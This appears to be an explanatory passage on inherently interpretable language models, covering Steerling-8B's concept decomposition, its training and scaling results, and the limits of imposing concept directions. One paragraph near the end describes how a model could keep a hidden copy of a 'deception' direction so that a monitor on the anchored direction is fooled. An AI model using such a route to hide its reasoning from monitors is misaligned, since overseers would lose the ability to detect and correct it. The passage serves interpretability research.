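Instead of adding concept directions to a finished model, developers can make them part of its last step. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens. Before it scores the possible tokens, a concept module splits each activation into three parts:

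$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers 33,732 labelled concepts, each with a learned direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second covers a larger set of unlabelled directions, and ε is the remainder. Since the model computes its logits linearly from h, each concept contributes exactly $k_i\langle K_i,w_y\rangle$ to the logit of token y.

Suppose the concept "baking" adds 2.0 to the logit for "oven", unlabelled directions add 0.7 and the remainder adds 0.3. Removing "baking" at this step while holding the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2.0, so an inspector doesn't need a separate experiment to measure this effect.

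However, the three parts would add up to h even if the concept directions were random, because ε is defined as the remainder. To judge the concepts, we need to know how much of the prediction the labelled ones explain and whether their labels are accurate. During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop ε so that the model can't rely on it. They also sometimes replace the predicted concept strengths with the true labels, which discourages the model from encoding other information in them. Further losses reward correct concept predictions, train the unlabelled directions to account for the rest of the activation, and penalize those directions for duplicating the labelled ones.

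The labels apply to passages, so the model has to work out which words express a concept. It combines the strengths at the masked tokens of a passage into

$$1-\prod_t(1-k_t),$$

which is close to 1 if the concept is strong at any token. But it is also 0.95 if 100 tokens each have a strength of only 0.03. A low concept loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has located the concept.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing budgets, with and without the concept module. As the budget grew, the models predicted concepts better, relied less on the remainder and separated labelled from unlabelled directions more cleanly. The tokens that each concept favoured also matched its label better, although the loss did not directly require this. By these measures, larger models need not be harder to interpret.

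The measures have gaps, though. The measure of reliance on the remainder counts unlabelled directions as explained. In the "oven" example, it would be 90 per cent, even though the labelled concept accounts for only two-thirds of the logit. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to the output would still be exact, but the explanation would omit the gender information.

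Annotators were shown lists of the words most associated with each concept, and they recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of their responses. Other annotators rated how well the names fit on a five-point scale, giving the automatic names an average of 3.98 and names written by people 3.50. These results support the names, but they don't show whether the model's strengths track the same concepts in new text.

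Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues describe the module's penalty as a small, fixed shift in the exponents that relate model size and loss to computing power. But the effect of a fixed shift in the exponent for loss grows with computing power. Over a thousandfold increase, a shift of 0.001 would change the loss by 0.7 per cent, and a shift of 0.01 would change it by 7 per cent.

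The model outputs the strengths of the labelled concepts, so researchers don't need to recover them afterwards. Madsen and colleagues also say that the design avoids superposition, but there are far more labelled concepts than dimensions, so their directions must still overlap. Editing these directions can have side effects. When the researchers subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They now subtract only the positive contributions to each token's score.

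### Which parts should be symmetric

A simplex suits labels that people want a model to treat as unrelated, and it can also help with rare classes. The last layer is the natural place for it, because earlier layers can then keep the distinctions that collapse removes, as they did in the image classifiers Harun and colleagues tested. No comparable experiment supports forcing a simplex on the middle layers of a language model.

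Equal spacing is often wrong for concepts. Making the directions for the twelve months perpendicular would lose the circular arrangement that shows how far apart the months are. For hierarchies, the result depends on what the penalty applies to. If "dog" adds (1, 0) and being a labrador adds a further (0, 1), labradors sit at (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the direction for dogs in general. A penalty on the two average positions would push labradors away from other dogs, whereas a penalty on the separate effects would not move them, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are already perpendicular. Zhou and Gerych also merge synonyms before training, since a penalty would otherwise separate "furry" from "fuzzy".

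Imposing a direction doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. A layer could write "deception" along an anchored direction and store a second copy elsewhere, and later layers could read only the copy. A monitor on the anchored direction would then detect deception perfectly, but deleting that direction wouldn't change the model's behavior. The architecture can prevent some of these workarounds. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, the later layers received only the SAE's output, so they had no direct access to anything the SAE left out, but they could still use a different combination of the SAE's features.

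The meaning of a fixed direction can change too. Miller and colleagues froze the SAE's directions but let its encoder keep learning, so a feature could have started responding to something else. They report that the features they examined kept the same concepts at every penalty strength. In ConceptBasis, the large image model stays frozen and the new directions exist only in the small networks' output. These directions can make that output easier to search or edit, but they don't show how the large model recognised the image.

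Steerling-8B's exact decomposition has a similar limit, because it starts at the last activation. It can show that "baking" raised the score of "oven" but not how earlier layers computed that the text was about baking. To steer the model, Madsen and colleagues also add a concept's direction at earlier layers. This works only to the extent that those layers represent the concept in the same way.

Later training can also make an imposed direction unreliable. The layers around a frozen direction can learn to bypass it, and a direction encouraged only by a penalty can drift once the penalty is removed. A developer who relies on an imposed direction would have to repeat the intervention tests after every round of fine-tuning, because a probe could stay accurate long after the model had stopped using the direction.
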